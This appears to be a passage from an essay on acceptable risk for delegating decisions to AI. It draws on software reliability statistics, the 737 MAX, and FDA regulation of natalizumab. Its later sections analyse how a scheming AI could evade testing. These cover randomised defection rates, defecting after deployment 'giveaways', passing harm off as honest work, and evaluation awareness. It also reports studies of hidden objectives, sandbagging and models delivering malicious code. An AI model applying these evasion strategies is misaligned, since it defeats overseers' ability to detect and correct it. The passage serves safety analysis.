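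The other is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and let the versions vote. If each of two versions failed once in 100,000 hours, and they failed independently, both would fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But programmers tend to find the same things difficult. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which 27 people wrote programs to the same specification and the researchers ran each program on a million test cases. The programs failed together far more often than independence would predict. Showing that two versions are independent at such low failure rates would require testing for joint failures, which takes as much testing as the method was supposed to save.

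Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached the same conclusion that year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They argued that someone who starts with no strong opinion about a program, and then sees it run for t hours without a failure, should expect about an even chance of a failure in the next t hours. If the program has run perfectly for ten years, that person should give it roughly a 50 per cent chance of running perfectly for another ten.

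They also explained why fixing faults brings diminishing returns. Edward Adams of IBM found that about a third of the faults in some large programs would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation. Removing one of these faults barely improves the program, and a program may contain many of them.

Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the reliability levels that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest". Designers can work within these levels if they don't rely on the software alone. At Sizewell B, the designers wanted the computerised shutdown system to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, and backed it up with a simpler hard-wired system. About 30,000 successful test demands would support that claim, which is feasible. Butler's group at NASA argued instead that because 10⁻⁹ is too small to measure, engineers must use the most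 rigorous methods available, such as mathematical proof that a program meets its specification.

### Adding what the assessor already believes

Littlewood and Strigini's even chance applies to someone who starts with no useful information. An assessor usually knows something about how a program was written, and Bayesian statistics can combine that knowledge with the test results. Before testing, the assessor assigns a probability to each possible failure rate. These probabilities are called a prior, and the test results then revise them. But few people can honestly supply a complete prior, and the details they invent may largely determine the answer.

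In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as a 90 per cent chance that the program contains no dangerous fault, instead of a full prior. The assessor then reports the least favourable result that any prior consistent with that statement would give.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, give general solutions and discuss this case, which Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo had studied earlier. Let c be the assessor's initial probability that the program is free of faults. If it has run for k hours without failing, the chance that it survives another m hours is at least the smallest value, over all failure rates q, of

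[c + (1 − c)(1 − q)ᵏ⁺ᵐ] / [c + (1 − c)(1 − q)ᵏ]

The worst q is in the middle of the range. A program that failed very often would have failed already, and one that almost never fails would probably survive the next m hours too. For c = 0.9, the formula gives these results:

| Future hours, compared with failure-free hours so far | Chance of no failure, all failure rates equally likely beforehand | Chance of no failure, 90% initial confidence, worst case |
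|---|---|---|
| One tenth as many | 91% | 99.6% |
| The same number | 50% | 97.4% |
| Ten times as many | 9% | 92.7% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 90% |

This is a serious reply to the 1993 papers. The hypothetical fleet above flies 90 million hours, and a failure rate exactly at the one-in-a-billion limit would give it a 91 per cent chance of flying them all safely. An assessor who starts with 90 per cent confidence that the program has no fault could claim a chance of nearly 93 per cent after 9 million failure-free hours, which 1,000 computers could complete in about a year. The two claims are not quite equivalent, because a fault in the program would be in every aircraft and could cause several crashes. The expected number of crashes in this worst case is about 0.2, compared with 0.09 for a steady rate at the limit.

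But nearly all the confidence in the last column was there before testing began. Testing raised the lifetime figure from 90 per cent to about 93, but it couldn't have established the initial 90. That has to come from evidence about the quality of the development, the same evidence that nobody has managed to convert into a failure rate. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that the partial priors strongly influence claims of very high reliability, and they call for work on when assessors can justify those priors.

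A single failure can also undo this confidence, because it proves that the program has a fault. Without other evidence, the worst-case chance of future success then falls to zero. To avoid this, the assessor also needs reason to believe that the program is very reliable even if it has faults.

When the initial evidence is weak, a cautious assessor needs much more testing. Salako and Muhammad considered an assessor who wants 99 per cent confidence that a safety system will work on its next 46 demands. If the assessor starts by treating every failure probability as equally likely, 4,602 successful demands are enough. If the assessor specifies only three parts of that prior and assumes the worst about the rest, between 39,000 and 47,000 are needed. After one failure, the requirement rises to between 52,000 and 63,000, and under some priors no number of later successes would be enough.

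All these results assume that test outcomes are independent of one another. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) applies the conservative method without that assumption. According to Salako and Muhammad, work of this kind shows that even small correlations can change the answer significantly.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

A manufacturer has to judge how bad a failure would be to know which limit applies. Boeing got this wrong on the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

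The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled at steep angles. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor showed the nose too high relative to the airflow. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On the Indonesian flight, operated by Lion Air, the sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down, and the pilots countered it more than 20 times before they lost control.

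Boeing had classified an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as major. For a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each, the limit for a major failure allows 30 such activations a year, while the catastrophic limit allows one in about 330 years. The classification mattered even more for the design. If Boeing had classified the failure as catastrophic, the rule against single failures would have barred it from relying on one sensor, however rarely that sensor failed.

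The classification assumed that a crew would recognise the problem and start correcting it within about four seconds, as Boeing expected. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in September 2019 that Boeing had tested this in a simulator by moving the tail as MCAS would, without simulating the sensor failure that might cause it. The test pilots therefore didn't face the other effects of a bad sensor, including a shaking control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude, which the Lion Air crew faced all at once.

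Indonesia's investigators concluded in October 2019 that the assumptions about pilots were wrong, although they were consistent with industry guidelines. Boeing and the FAA had considered a single sensor acceptable because of those assumptions and an incomplete review of the other cockpit effects. The investigators said the design met the certification requirements.

Other findings are more critical of Boeing. In 2020 the House transportation committee reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and had described the result as "catastrophic". Boeing later allowed MCAS to move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at one time, up from 0.6. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that key FAA certification engineers didn't know about the change.

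The investigators disagreed about how much the pilots contributed. The Ethiopians blamed MCAS in their final report, published in December 2022. The US National Transportation Safety Board accepted that MCAS played a role but complained that the report had largely ignored the crew's performance. This disagreement matters little for the classification, which was supposed to allow for the pilots who would actually be flying.

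The FAA also had a chance to correct the error. In December 2018, after the first crash, its analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if nobody fixed MCAS. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came three months later.

Congress responded with a law in 2020, and the FAA's 2024 guidance accordingly puts more weight on documenting failures and the time pilots need to respond. Manufacturers should now consider what happens if a crew doesn't react as expected, and whether the system needs to change. But the FAA still considers it infeasible to put a probability on crew error, and analysts may still assume that pilots will do the right thing if the warnings are recognisable and the workload isn't excessive. In the chain from motive to harm, that amounts to assuming a zero probability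 that nobody stops the act.

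## How medicine weighs risk against benefit

Medical regulators weigh a product's risks against its benefits to the people who use it, rather than applying a single limit like aviation's one in a billion. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal side effect would keep a headache pill off the market, but doctors accept worse odds when they treat cancer. This approach seems to suit delegation to AI, since people would only hand important decisions to an AI system in the hope of a large benefit. But patients who take a dangerous drug have usually agreed to the risk, while many of the people affected by an AI system's decisions will not have agreed to it.

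### Regulation without a fixed limit

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may approve a drug only if it is safe and effective. Since every drug can do harm, the agency counts a drug as safe when its benefits outweigh its risks. The FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) describes how reviewers decide. They consider the disease, the existing treatments, the drug's benefits, and its risks, including how doctors could manage them. For each, they record the evidence, the uncertainties and their conclusions. They then make a judgement about that particular drug, without using a formula to combine the four.

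The FDA tolerates more risk, and more uncertainty about risk, when a disease is serious and patients have no good alternative, and less when a medicine is preventive, because the people taking it may be healthy. Two drugs with the same side effects can therefore get opposite decisions. The FDA may also refuse a drug that some patients want if it would do more harm than good across the intended population and nobody can tell in advance which patients would benefit.

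Manufacturers of medical devices follow a more formal process, set out in ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), the international standard known as ISO 14971. The manufacturer lists the hazards, estimates how likely and how severe the harm from each would be, and compares the results with criteria it has already set. It then reduces the risks that fail. Whatever danger remains after these measures is the residual risk. (The residual probability of a misaligned motive, by contrast, does not depend on safeguards.)

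The manufacturer must also judge the overall residual risk, since many small risks can add up to a large one. A device with 50 hazards, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of seriously injuring a patient, has a total risk of about 1 in 200.

ISO requires the criteria to be objective but doesn't specify an acceptable level of risk. So the company that profits from the device also proposes how dangerous it is allowed to be, and Khlaaf and West object to the same arrangement in AI. Medicine has more checks on this than AI does. Regulators review the riskier devices before sale, and ISO leaves it to others, often a doctor who knows the patient's health and wishes, to decide whether to use a device on a particular patient.

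### The break-even probability

Doctors often have to choose a treatment before they know whether the patient has the disease. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published a rule for this in 1975 and extended it in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the derivation. Let q be the probability that the patient has the disease, and give each of the four possible outcomes a value:

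| | Has the disease | Does not have it |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | U₁ | U₂ |
| Do not treat | U₃ | U₄ |

Treating has an expected value of qU₁ + (1 − q)U₂, and not treating has an expected value of qU₃ + (1 − q)U₄. Call the gain from treating a sick patient B = U₁ − U₃, and the loss from treating a healthy one L = U₄ − U₂. The two options are equally good when

qB = (1 − q)L, so q = L/(B + L)

The doctor should treat if the disease is more likely than that. The same result can be written in terms of the probability p = 1 − q that the treatment is a mistake:

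p = B/(B + L)

An action that gains B if all is well and loses L if it isn't breaks even on average when the probability of loss is B/(B + L). If the possible loss is nine times the gain, this break-even probability is B/10B, or 10 per cent. If the loss is 999 times the gain, it is 0.1 per cent, because in 1,000 such actions, 999 would gain B each and one would lose 999B, for a total of zero. Some proposed limits for AI rest on this calculation. The break-even probability is a ceiling, since acting at exactly that level gains nothing on average.

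The 1980 paper added the option of testing first. Suppose now that the benefit of treating a sick patient is nine times the harm of treating a healthy one, so treatment is worthwhile if the probability of disease is above 10 per cent. A harmless test detects 90 per cent of cases and wrongly flags 10 per cent of healthy people. If the probability of disease is below 1.2 per cent before the test, it stays below 10 per cent even after a positive result, so the doctor should neither test nor treat. If it is above 50 per cent, it stays above 10 per cent even after a negative result, so the doctor should treat without testing. The test is useful only between these two probabilities, where its result can change the decision.

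According to Djulbegovic and colleagues, doctors have not used the rule much, partly because its thresholds look implausibly far from the ones they act on. One possible reason is that the basic rule leaves out how the patient feels about different outcomes. Their version multiplies the harm of treatment by a weight for the patient's values. If a patient minds that harm three times as much, a ratio of 9 becomes 27, and the break-even probability falls from 10 per cent to 3.6 per cent.

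Felder and Mayrhofer (2017), in *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic risk*, point out another gap in the classic rule, which allows for a wrong diagnosis but not for a treatment that fails in a patient who has the disease. If the treatment works only half the time, B is half as large, and the 10 per cent falls to about 5. An AI system with no hidden motive could also fail to deliver what its developer hoped for, so B should be discounted there too.

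### Natalizumab

Natalizumab, sold as Tysabri, is a monthly infusion for multiple sclerosis (MS), a disease in which the immune system damages the brain and spinal cord. The FDA approved it in November 2004 on one year of data. Robert Temple, a senior official in the FDA's drug centre, recalled in *Uncertainty in Benefit and Risk* (2014) that it reduced the relapse rate by about 68 per cent relative to a placebo, a large effect compared with that of the two kinds of drug then available.

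Within months, doctors found progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML) in two MS patients taking the drug. PML is a brain infection that usually kills or severely disables, caused by a virus that most people carry without harm. The manufacturers, Biogen Idec and Elan, withdrew natalizumab in February 2005. A search of the trial records found a third case, in a patient with Crohn's disease. Two of the three patients died.

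The trials before approval found no PML, but Jones and Katz, in *Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy (PML) in Natalizumab-Treated Patients*, note that only about 1,100 MS patients had by then taken natalizumab for a year or more. By the rule used for failure-free software tests, finding no cases in 1,100 patients rules out only risks above about 1 in 370. The trials were also too short, because both MS patients who developed PML had taken the drug for more than two years.

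Researchers led by Tarek Yousry then examined 3,116 people who had taken natalizumab in trials, for 18 months on average. In a 2006 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, they estimated the risk at about 1 in 1,000, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 360. The interval is wide because there were only three cases. According to Psychiatric Times, FDA staff told the agency's advisers in March 2006 that the risk was "not well quantified" and that it was unclear for which patients it would be acceptable.

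The advisers nevertheless voted unanimously to bring the drug back, after hearing from patients who wanted it despite knowing that it could kill them. The FDA agreed on 5 June 2006. Russell Katz, who ran its neurology division, said he expected more deaths but that the benefit outweighed them, according to California Healthline's *FDA Approves Restricted Return of Tysabri*.

Suppose a patient who gets PML loses 30 years of healthy life. By the break-even rule, a 1 in 1,000 risk of PML is worth taking if the drug otherwise gives the patient more than about 11 days of healthy life. Unlike a headache pill, a drug that prevents most relapses of a disabling disease can plausibly do that.

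The FDA also restricted who could take natalizumab and how. It recommended the drug mainly for people whom other MS drugs had failed, and barred patients from taking it alongside those drugs. The FDA's *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri)* describes a compulsory programme in which patients had a brain scan before starting the drug and saw a doctor after three months, six months and every six months after that. Before each dose, staff at the infusion centre went through a checklist of symptoms, and if the patient reported any, they needed the doctor's permission to give the drug.

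The ban on combinations was based on a reasonable guess about the cause, since both MS patients had also been taking interferon. But in 2008 two more patients developed PML while taking natalizumab alone. As cases accumulated, data from the programme showed that the risk depended on how long patients had taken the drug, whether they had previously taken drugs that suppress the immune system, and whether their blood contained antibodies to the virus.

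The average risk rose as patients stayed on the drug for longer. Bloomgren, Richman and colleagues (2012) counted 212 cases among 99,571 patients, or 2.1 per 1,000, in *Risk of natalizumab-associated progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy*. The figure was 4.2 per 1,000 by June 2016, well outside the original interval, and 3.4 by February 2024, according to Glenn, Berger and McEntire (2025) in *Natalizumab-associated progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy*. The original interval, which allowed for the small number of cases, was not wrong about the first 18 months, but it could not account for years of treatment that nobody had yet had.

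The average also hid enormous differences between patients. The Malta Medicines Authority's *Tysabri (Natalizumab) Healthcare Professional Guide* (2026) gives these estimates for people who have never taken immunosuppressants:

| Year of treatment | PML cases per 1,000, low antibody level | PML cases per 1,000, high antibody level |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Third | 0.2 | 3 |
| Sixth | 0.6 | 10 |

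A patient in the bottom right cell faces a risk 100 times that of a patient in the top left. On the assumption above, the drug would have to be worth about 111 days of healthy life in that one year to justify that risk.

The benefit changed as well. Glenn and colleagues report that ocrelizumab, a newer drug, controls MS about as well as natalizumab, with a PML risk orders of magnitude lower. B is the advantage over the next best option, so it is now close to zero for a new patient who could take either drug, and so is the tolerable risk of PML. Natalizumab remains useful for people with no sign of the virus and for those who don't respond to other drugs.

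The FDA never stated how much risk would be too much. In 2011 Hughes, one of its safety officials, ended a list of unanswered questions in *Changes in the Incidence of PML in Tysabri-treated Patients* with "What is an acceptable level of risk?"

### Asking patients how much risk they would accept

Researchers have tried to answer that question by asking patients, usually with a discrete-choice experiment. Each patient sees pairs of imaginary treatments with different benefits and risks, and picks one from each pair. Researchers then use a statistical model to estimate from these choices how much each feature matters. The maximum acceptable risk for a benefit is the added risk that exactly cancels it. If a two-year delay in disability adds 0.6 to a treatment's score, and each 0.1 percentage points of fatal risk subtracts 0.2, the maximum acceptable risk for that delay is 0.3 percentage points.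 This method applies the break-even rule in reverse, because researchers use the risks patients accept to infer how they value the loss relative to the gain.

In a study published in 2009, F. Reed Johnson and colleagues found that 651 MS patients would, on average, accept a 0.38 per cent yearly risk of death or disability from PML in return for having one relapse instead of four and going five years instead of three before their disease got worse. That is nearly four times the 1 in 1,000 estimate, which also covered 18 months instead of 12. This suggests that the people who spoke to the FDA's advisers were not unusual in wanting the drug. But for patients with high antibody levels, the risk exceeds 0.38 per cent a year from the fourth year of treatment.

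The FDA first used such an experiment to help decide on a device in January 2015, when it approved the Maestro system, an implant that treats obesity by sending electrical pulses to a nerve between the brain and the stomach. In a trial of 233 patients, those with a working implant lost 8.5 percentage points more of their excess weight than the control group, so the trial missed its target of a 10-point difference.

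The agency had sponsored a survey of 540 American adults with obesity, which Martin Ho and colleagues published in 2015. Respondents chose between imaginary weight-loss devices that differed in features including the weight lost, how long the loss lasted, side effects and the risk of death. One result was that a risk-tolerant patient would accept a 1 in 10,000 risk of death from a device that took off about 10 per cent of body weight for five years. The FDA said that it had considered the survey, later trial data and its advisers' views, and that a group of patients would accept the implant's risks for the weight loss it offered.

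Answers about imaginary devices may not match what people would do in a real clinic, and many people have trouble telling a risk of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000. The survey is still better evidence of what patients want than a regulator's guess. The FDA also needed only some patients to accept the trade, because everyone else could decline the implant.

### When the people at risk have not agreed

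People cannot opt out of the effects of a decision that an AI system makes for a whole society. If a developer hands its safety research to a system with a misaligned motive, the harm could reach people who have never used its products. Asking the most risk-tolerant tenth of the public whether the risk is acceptable would prove very little, because the other nine tenths would face it too.

The FDA counts the danger that opioids pose to people other than the patient, such as those who misuse them or take them by accident, and it considers how infections spread when it reviews vaccines. ISO notes that people judge a risk differently when their exposure seems involuntary, and British nuclear regulators set a stricter limit for the public than for workers partly for that reason. A government could consent on its citizens' behalf to delegating consequential decisions to AI, as governments have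 done for nuclear reactors. That consent justifies the risk less well than a patient's own consent does, because it binds people who would have refused, which is a reason for a stricter limit than patients set for themselves.

The patient who takes the risk of natalizumab also gets the benefit of fewer relapses. The break-even rule adds up gains and losses regardless of who gets them, which matters less when one person gets both. When a company delegates decisions to an AI, it might take the gain while strangers bear most of the loss. Suppose the loss is 999 times the gain, so the break-even probability is 0.1 per cent. A company that keeps the whole gain but bears only a tenth of the loss would calculate its own break-even probability as about 1 per cent, so it could accept ten times too much risk even if it were honest about the odds.

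Monitoring natalizumab was useful mainly for learning how risky the drug was. The programme recorded both the cases and the number of people treated, so the FDA could revise its estimate of the risk as each new case appeared. Jones and Katz were less sure that monitoring protected patients, and ended their presentation by asking whether it really helped. The FDA could learn from the data because one patient's infection had little to do with another's, so a hundred thousand patients amounted to a hundred thousand partly independent trials. A hundred thousand copies of one AI system with the same hidden motive might amount to only one. A scheming AI would also behave better before an audit, whereas a viral infection does not change because a brain scan is due.

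Withdrawal limited the damage in 2005 because the manufacturers could stop supplying the drug at once. But PML has appeared after patients stopped treatment, and according to the FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, most natalizumab patients who stopped because of PML then had a dangerous inflammatory reaction as their immune systems recovered. AI developers could also limit damage by withdrawing a system if people can later check and redo the work delegated to it. This would be much harder once the system had helped to approve its successors, because they would remain in use after it was withdrawn.

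## What testing can show about a hidden motive

The FDA revised its estimate of natalizumab's risk as new cases appeared. A developer can revise its estimate of a misaligned motive in a similar way, using Bayes' rule:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(evidence | misaligned) / P(evidence | aligned)

The odds of a misaligned motive after the developer sees the evidence (the posterior odds) equal the odds beforehand (the prior odds) multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio measures how much more probable the evidence is if the system has such a motive than if it doesn't. Suppose a developer initially puts the chance of a misaligned motive at 25 per cent, or odds of 1 to 3. The system then passes an audit that every aligned system would pass and half of misaligned systems would pass. The likelihood ratio is 0.5, so the odds fall to 1 to 6, or about 14 per cent.

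In the earlier example of a company that lets an AI direct the work, the largest acceptable probability of a misaligned motive after testing was 1 in 8,550. Reducing the probability from 25 per cent to that level requires evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 1 in 2,850. If aligned systems always produce this evidence, a misaligned one must produce it less than about once in 2,850 times.

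### Where the prior comes from

The published priors are judgements, because nobody has a large set of advanced AI systems with known motives to count. The best-known comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who put the chance of scheming at about 25 per cent in *Scheming AIs* (2023). His figure assumes that developers use fairly standard methods to train goal-directed systems that are sophisticated enough to scheme. He worried that many different goals would give a system reason to perform well in training to gain power later, so training could easily arrive at one of them. But he also thought that scheming might be a poor way to gain power, and that training might select against schemers because they have to do extra strategic reasoning.

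Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously was perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. They argued that the reasoning behind counting possible goals would also predict that trained neural networks usually fail on new data, because far more functions fit the training data and fail on new data than fit both. In fact, trained networks usually do well on new data. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research gave an estimate closer to Carlsmith's in *How will we update about scheming?* (2025). He put the chance that the first AIs able to replace top human experts would be schemers at about 25 per cent.

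A 25 per cent chance that a model is scheming has odds more than 300 times those of a 0.1 per cent chance. Someone who starts at 0.1 per cent could get below 1 in 8,550 after the model passes a single audit that misses one schemer in nine, but someone who starts at 25 per cent would need several such audits with independent errors. The starting estimate therefore matters as much as most of the testing a developer could do.

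These are also priors for scheming, which is narrower than having a misaligned motive, since a system can have a bad aim without trying to hide it. A prior must also leave out the evidence that will be used to update it. Someone whose prior is low because today's models seem well behaved can't count the same good behaviour again as a test result.

### A thousand clean tests

In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) work through a simple case. A company tests an AI coding assistant 1,000 times. An aligned assistant always tries to write secure code, while a misaligned one would like to "defect" by planting security flaws. The company then uses the assistant 10,000 times, but only if it sees no defection in the tests. For illustration, they assume a 50 per cent prior probability that the assistant is misaligned.

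If a misaligned assistant defects at random 1 per cent of the time, it passes all 1,000 tests with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. That is also the likelihood ratio, so a clean record lowers the odds of misalignment from even to below 1 in 20,000. Most confidence in testing rests on this reasoning, which resembles the 3/n rule for failure-free software.

A misaligned assistant that recognises every test can behave perfectly until deployment and then defect with any frequency. Passing a test is then equally likely with or without the hidden motive, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and a starting probability of 50 per cent stays at 50 per cent however many tests the assistant passes.

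The company's best hope is an assistant that can never tell a test from real use. It then has to choose one probability of defecting, p, for both. If it values each successful defection equally and gains nothing from complying, it maximises

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ × 10,000p

The assistant's best choice is to defect with probability p = 1/1,001 on each use. It then escapes detection about 37 per cent of the time, and if it does, it defects about 10 times in 10,000 uses. Kovařík and colleagues find this encouraging, because testing catches many misaligned systems and leads the rest to defect less often.

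They don't calculate the probability of misalignment after a clean record in this case, but a likelihood ratio of 0.37 lowers it from 50 to about 27 per cent. More tests barely change that figure, because a misaligned assistant would defect less often if it faced more of them. With 10,000 tests, it would still escape detection about 37 per cent of the time, but it would defect only about once in 10,000 uses. More testing can therefore greatly reduce the harm while barely reducing the developer's uncertainty about the motive.

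That is reassuring if the harm comes from many small defections. Delegation also creates chances to do serious damage with a single act. Suppose the assistant wants only one successful defection after deployment. It now maximises

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ × [1 − (1 − p)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰]

The best strategy for a model with a hidden motive is to defect at random on about one in 4,200 inputs. It then passes the tests 79 per cent of the time and, once deployed, succeeds 91 per cent of the time.

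| A misaligned assistant that | Passes 1,000 tests | Probability of misalignment after a clean record | Average defections in 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects at random 1% of the time | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 23,000 | 100 |
| Recognises every test | Always | 50% | Up to 10,000 |
| Can't recognise tests and wants many defections | 37% | 27% | 10 |
| Can't recognise tests and wants one defection | 79% | 44% | 2.4 |

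Running 100,000 tests, ten for every later use, would cut the chance of success in the last row from 91 to 9 per cent. Few developers could run ten realistic tests for every real decision, and some decisions are too unusual to test in advance.

An assistant that values being in service may never defect. Kovařík and colleagues derive a formula under which this happens if the assistant values complying in deployment at more than about a thousandth of the value it places on defecting. It then passes every test and does no harm, and the probability of misalignment stays at 50 per cent. But it behaves well only as long as it can't tell when testing has ended.

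### When some systems recognise the tests

A developer won't know which row of the table applies. Let w be the probability that a misaligned system recognises every test, and suppose that otherwise it defects at random 1 per cent of the time. The chance of a clean record from a misaligned system is then

w + (1 − w) × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰

Suppose an AI with a misaligned motive has a probability w of hiding it in every test, however many the developer runs, and an AI without one always passes. If the two are equally likely before testing, a perfect record can't lower the odds of a misaligned motive below w to 1. If w is 10 per cent, the probability of a misaligned motive after a perfect record is still about 9 per cent.

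| Prior | w = 0 | w = 1% | w = 10% | w = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 23,000 | 1% | 9% | 33% |
| 25% | 1 in 69,000 | 0.3% | 3% | 14% |
| 0.1% | 1 in 23 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 |

With a 25 per cent prior, meeting the 1 in 8,550 limit after 1,000 tests requires w to be about 1 in 3,000 or less. The tests can't establish that, because a misaligned system that can spot a test would pass them. A developer would need some other reason to believe that the kind of system they are testing can't do this.

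Kovařík and colleagues also describe an AI that usually can't tell whether it is being tested but sometimes sees a giveaway, something that could appear only in a test or only in real use. The best strategy for a misaligned AI depends on which of the two contains giveaways. If they appear in real use, such as news more recent than the tests, the AI can comply until it sees one and so pass every test. If 1 per cent of real inputs contain a giveaway, the AI can defect about 100 times in 10,000 uses, and adding tests doesn't change this.

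If giveaways appear mostly in tests, an ordinary-looking input suggests real use, and the AI may defect whenever it sees no giveaway. Extra tests do help in this case, because a few will look ordinary. If 1 test in 10,000 lacks a giveaway, 1,000 tests catch such an AI about 10 per cent of the time, and 10,000 tests catch it about 63 per cent of the time.

All of this assumes that the company notices when the AI defects. Kovařík and colleagues also consider an AI that can "pretend", meaning it can serve its own aim in ways the evaluator can't distinguish from compliance. A misaligned AI with that option never has a reason to comply honestly, and the company can learn nothing from its record about flaws the AI can pass off as honest work. Alignment research offers many chances to pretend, because a biased choice of experiment can look like ordinary bad judgement.

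The model is deliberately crude, and Kovařík and colleagues warn against treating results about it as results about reality. Even so, the number of tests probably matters much less than whether a misaligned system could tell that they were tests, which is the model's most useful lesson.

### How often models recognise a test

A model's ability to tell when it is being tested is called evaluation awareness. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked which came from evaluations. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. This means that, given one evaluation and one real conversation, it would rate the evaluation as more likely to be a test about 83 per cent of the time. The human baseline was 0.92.

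Other researchers look for remarks about testing in what a model writes as it works. Anthropic's report on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, found such remarks in about 13 per cent of transcripts from its automated audits.

A model's written reasoning can badly understate how often it suspects a test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute gave eight models 100 simulated hacking exercises to see whether they would attack outsiders unconnected to the task. Claude Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in its reasoning in only 2 per cent of runs. When asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45 per cent of the time. The question may have prompted the suspicion, so the true rate during the task could be anywhere between the two figures,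 or outside that range if the model had suspicions it never wrote down.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in 89 per cent of runs that its tools were returning fabricated results. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24 per cent of runs, and the other models each did so in less than 10 per cent. This is awareness of a simulation, which differs from awareness of an alignment test and may have the opposite effect. A model that thinks its target is fake may attack more freely, while one that thinks someone is checking its values may behave better.

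Apparent progress in alignment is hard to interpret when models suspect they are being tested. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, compared with 1 per cent for Claude Opus 5, 0.3 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1 and zero for Claude Opus 5.5. But the newer models were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently credit the improvement to better alignment. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for scheming, had the same difficulty in 2025. Training reduced covert rule-breaking by OpenAI's o3 from 13 per cent of test runs to 0.4 per cent, but it also made the model more aware of being tested, and they found that this awareness reduced the rule-breaking.

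The quantity w is the chance that a misaligned system recognises every test on which it would otherwise have defected, and none of these percentages measures it. If a system recognised a random 45 per cent of 1,000 tests, the other 550 would still be informative. A system that defected on 1 per cent of the tests it didn't recognise would get through all 550 without defecting only about once in 250 attempts. But recognition is unlikely to be random. The most tempting opportunities, such as a password left in plain sight or an unguarded copy of the model's own code, are also the most likely to look staged. A system could therefore fail to recognise hundreds of dull tests and still recognise the few on which it would have defected.

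### Planted motives

Researchers can test an audit by building a model with a hidden aim and seeing whether auditors find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit supposed flaws in the software that scores AI answers during training, and to avoid admitting it. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model. The three teams with access to its internals and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not.

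By the reasoning behind the 3/n rule, three successes out of three are compatible with a method that misses up to 63 per cent of such models. At that miss rate, a clean audit would lower a 25 per cent prior only to about 17 per cent. The exercise also included no model without a hidden motive, so it couldn't measure false alarms. Customers and most independent testers are in a similar position to the fourth team, because they don't see a commercial model's internals or training data.

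Automated auditors did worse on the same model. In July 2025 Anthropic reported that a single AI investigator found the hidden objective 13 per cent of the time, and that pooling the findings of many investigators raised this to 42 per cent. If a method that misses 58 per cent of hidden objectives found nothing, it would lower a 25 per cent prior probability of a hidden objective to about 16 per cent.

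In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Jordan Taylor and colleagues at AISI tested whether deliberate underperformance could be detected. One team prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed under certain conditions, and a second team tried to identify them but couldn't reliably tell them from the others. Further training brought out the hidden ability, but it sometimes also improved models that hadn't been underperforming deliberately, so they could be mistaken for ones that had.

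Detection rates for planted motives carry over to real ones only if the real motives resemble the planted ones. Researchers usually plant an aim with a short burst of extra training, and a motive that developed over the whole of training might be embedded more deeply in the system. The models with planted aims also had little reason of their own to resist the audit. A real schemer might therefore be harder to find, although a natural motive could also leave traces that nobody thinks to plant. Calibrating an audit properly would require naturally misaligned systems that somebody had already identified by other means.

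### What interpretability can add

A misaligned system can choose what to show in any test of its behaviour. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, might get around this, because a system may have less control over its internal activity than over its answers. Delaney and colleagues say developers should report interpretability results as evidence of motive, along with the results of staged temptations, cases where a system gamed a score, and logs of misbehaviour in real use.

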